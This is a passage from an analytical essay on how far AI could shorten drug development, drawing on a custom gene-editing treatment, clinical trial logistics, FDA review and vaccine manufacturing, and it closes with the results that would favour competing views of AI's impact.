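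OpenAI includes the case in a survey of areas where AI is already producing results, but its description gives AI no part in it. The time savings mostly came from other things:

- The team knew which mutation to correct, and it had already practiced making editors for other liver diseases.
- Base editing had existed since 2016, and fatty particles like those in messenger RNA vaccines could carry the editor to the liver.
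- Companies made the ingredients quickly and donated some of the work, while researchers ran safety tests in mice and monkeys alongside the manufacturing.
- The FDA gave permission about a week after receiving the application.

Skipping the usual series of trials saved the most time. The doctors had one patient, who faced a serious risk of death or brain damage, and they could start with a low dose and watch him closely. KJ could later eat more protein and take less medicine, and he went home that June. His doctors did not know how long the benefit would last. They also had no comparison group, but the result is more persuasive than it would be for most illnesses because the mutation was known and the disease rarely improves on its own.

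Software helped scientists predict where the editor might cut or change the wrong DNA, but they also checked this in the laboratory. Suppose choosing the editor took two of the six months. An AI that chose it instantly would have cut the wait to four months, which could matter for a sick baby. Making and testing the drug would still have taken those four months.

AI could make a bigger difference if doctors wanted to treat thousands of people this way. OpenAI says roughly 30,000 known single-letter mutations are associated with human disease. If one scientist took two months to design an editor for each, designing them all would take 5,000 years. AI could do many of these designs at once, though each patient might still wait almost as long as KJ did.

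Approval rules could then become the main limit. If every new editor needed its own full set of animal studies and trials, few companies would make drugs for diseases with only a handful of patients. In November 2025 FDA leaders proposed a way to approve some customized treatments based on results from a few patients and a plausible biological explanation. AI could help predict which editors are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to another, but the FDA would still have to decide how much evidence to accept.

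### Doing a crash program's paperwork cheaply

Crash programs sped up many ordinary tasks by paying more people to do them. AI might do some of the same work for an ordinary drug, whose maker would never receive that much money. In its COVID-19 vaccine trial, Pfizer used a machine-learning tool to find errors in the data. The company said the data were ready for review 22 hours after the trial reached its planned number of cases, and that the tool saved a month. If so, the tool shortened the program from about 365 days to 335, or by 8 percent, much more than an instant vaccine design would have.

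Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and runs their trials, says AI can save up to half of a trial's time. The savings come from work such as recruiting patients, preparing regulatory filings and analyzing results, according to *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026). AI does not shorten the time patients spend taking the drug.

So the same software would shorten some trials by a much larger percentage than others. Suppose a trial needs 16 months to recruit patients and 6 months for paperwork and analysis, and AI halves both. If patients take the drug for 12 weeks, as they did in the rentosertib trial, the total falls from about 25 months to 14, or by 44 percent. If they take it for three years, as they might in an osteoporosis trial, the total falls from 58 months to 47, or by 19 percent.

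Recruitment may also be harder to halve than paperwork. AI can search medical records for suitable patients, but patients have to agree to take part, and clinics need enough nurses to see them. Formation Bio has a commercial reason to be optimistic. It has sold one drug to Sanofi for up to €545 million and held a minority stake in another that Eli Lilly bought. Those sales show that companies wanted the drugs, but not that AI halved the length of the trials. OpenAI cites a broader estimate that AI tools could cut clinical timelines by more than 20 percent.

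The FDA also began using AI in its reviews in May 2025, and that December it qualified an AI tool for assessing liver disease in trials. If AI cut the usual ten-month review to three weeks, an ordinary drug would reach patients about nine months sooner, saving about 5 percent of the 14.1 years. The agency made its COVID-19 vaccine decisions in about three weeks, but partly by accepting less follow-up, which a faster review cannot replace.

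In manufacturing, AI could help engineers find better settings sooner. Pfizer expected its weekly vaccine output to almost triple between early February and mid-March 2021. If it had known all the improvements in advance and made them immediately, it might have produced about 25 million more doses over those six weeks. That is an upper limit on what AI could have added, because workers still had to install equipment and regulators had to approve process changes.

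Anthropic, which sells AI for scientific work, acknowledges that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability. This fits Teslo's argument fairly well, but one could reply that if AI can recruit patients, prepare filings and monitor factories, then intelligence can help with some of the problems in trials and production.

### What results would favor each view

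The testing-and-production view would look stronger if AI-designed drugs kept reaching human trials in two or three years but still took about eight more years to win approval. The best test would be drugs that work extremely well. If their trials also took about eight years, even when companies used AI for recruitment and paperwork, Amodei would be wrong that better drugs pass through the system much faster. A large backlog of good candidates waiting for trial sites or factories would also support this view.

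The most useful test of the earlier-knowledge view is to compare familiar and unfamiliar targets. If AI produced excellent drugs for targets that scientists already understood but did no better than usual against Alzheimer's disease or HIV, missing discoveries would probably be the reason. A high phase 1 success rate with an ordinary phase 2 rate would also fit this view, because researchers usually learn in phase 2 whether the target matters to the disease. The current results lean that way, but ten trials are not much evidence.

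If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 28 to 50 percent, about 50 completed trials would give researchers a 90 percent chance of detecting the change. They would have to count every drug that entered phase 2, including those that companies quietly dropped, and compare drugs for similar diseases. A clear improvement among drugs aimed at targets that AI had discovered would be good evidence for the returns-to-intelligence view.

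That view would gain even more support if AI found ways around the slow steps. It might discover a blood test that reliably predicts the benefit of an Alzheimer's drug, and regulators might accept the test after checking it against trials of several kinds of drug. A trial that now takes years could then take months. Amodei's forecast also requires many such advances at once, so a few spectacular drugs would not confirm it. Approvals are easy to count, and the FDA has approved about 50 new drugs a year throughout the recent growth of AI, according to Perrigo. A lasting rise to several hundred a year, with drugs as beneficial as today's, would be hard to explain if intelligence added little.
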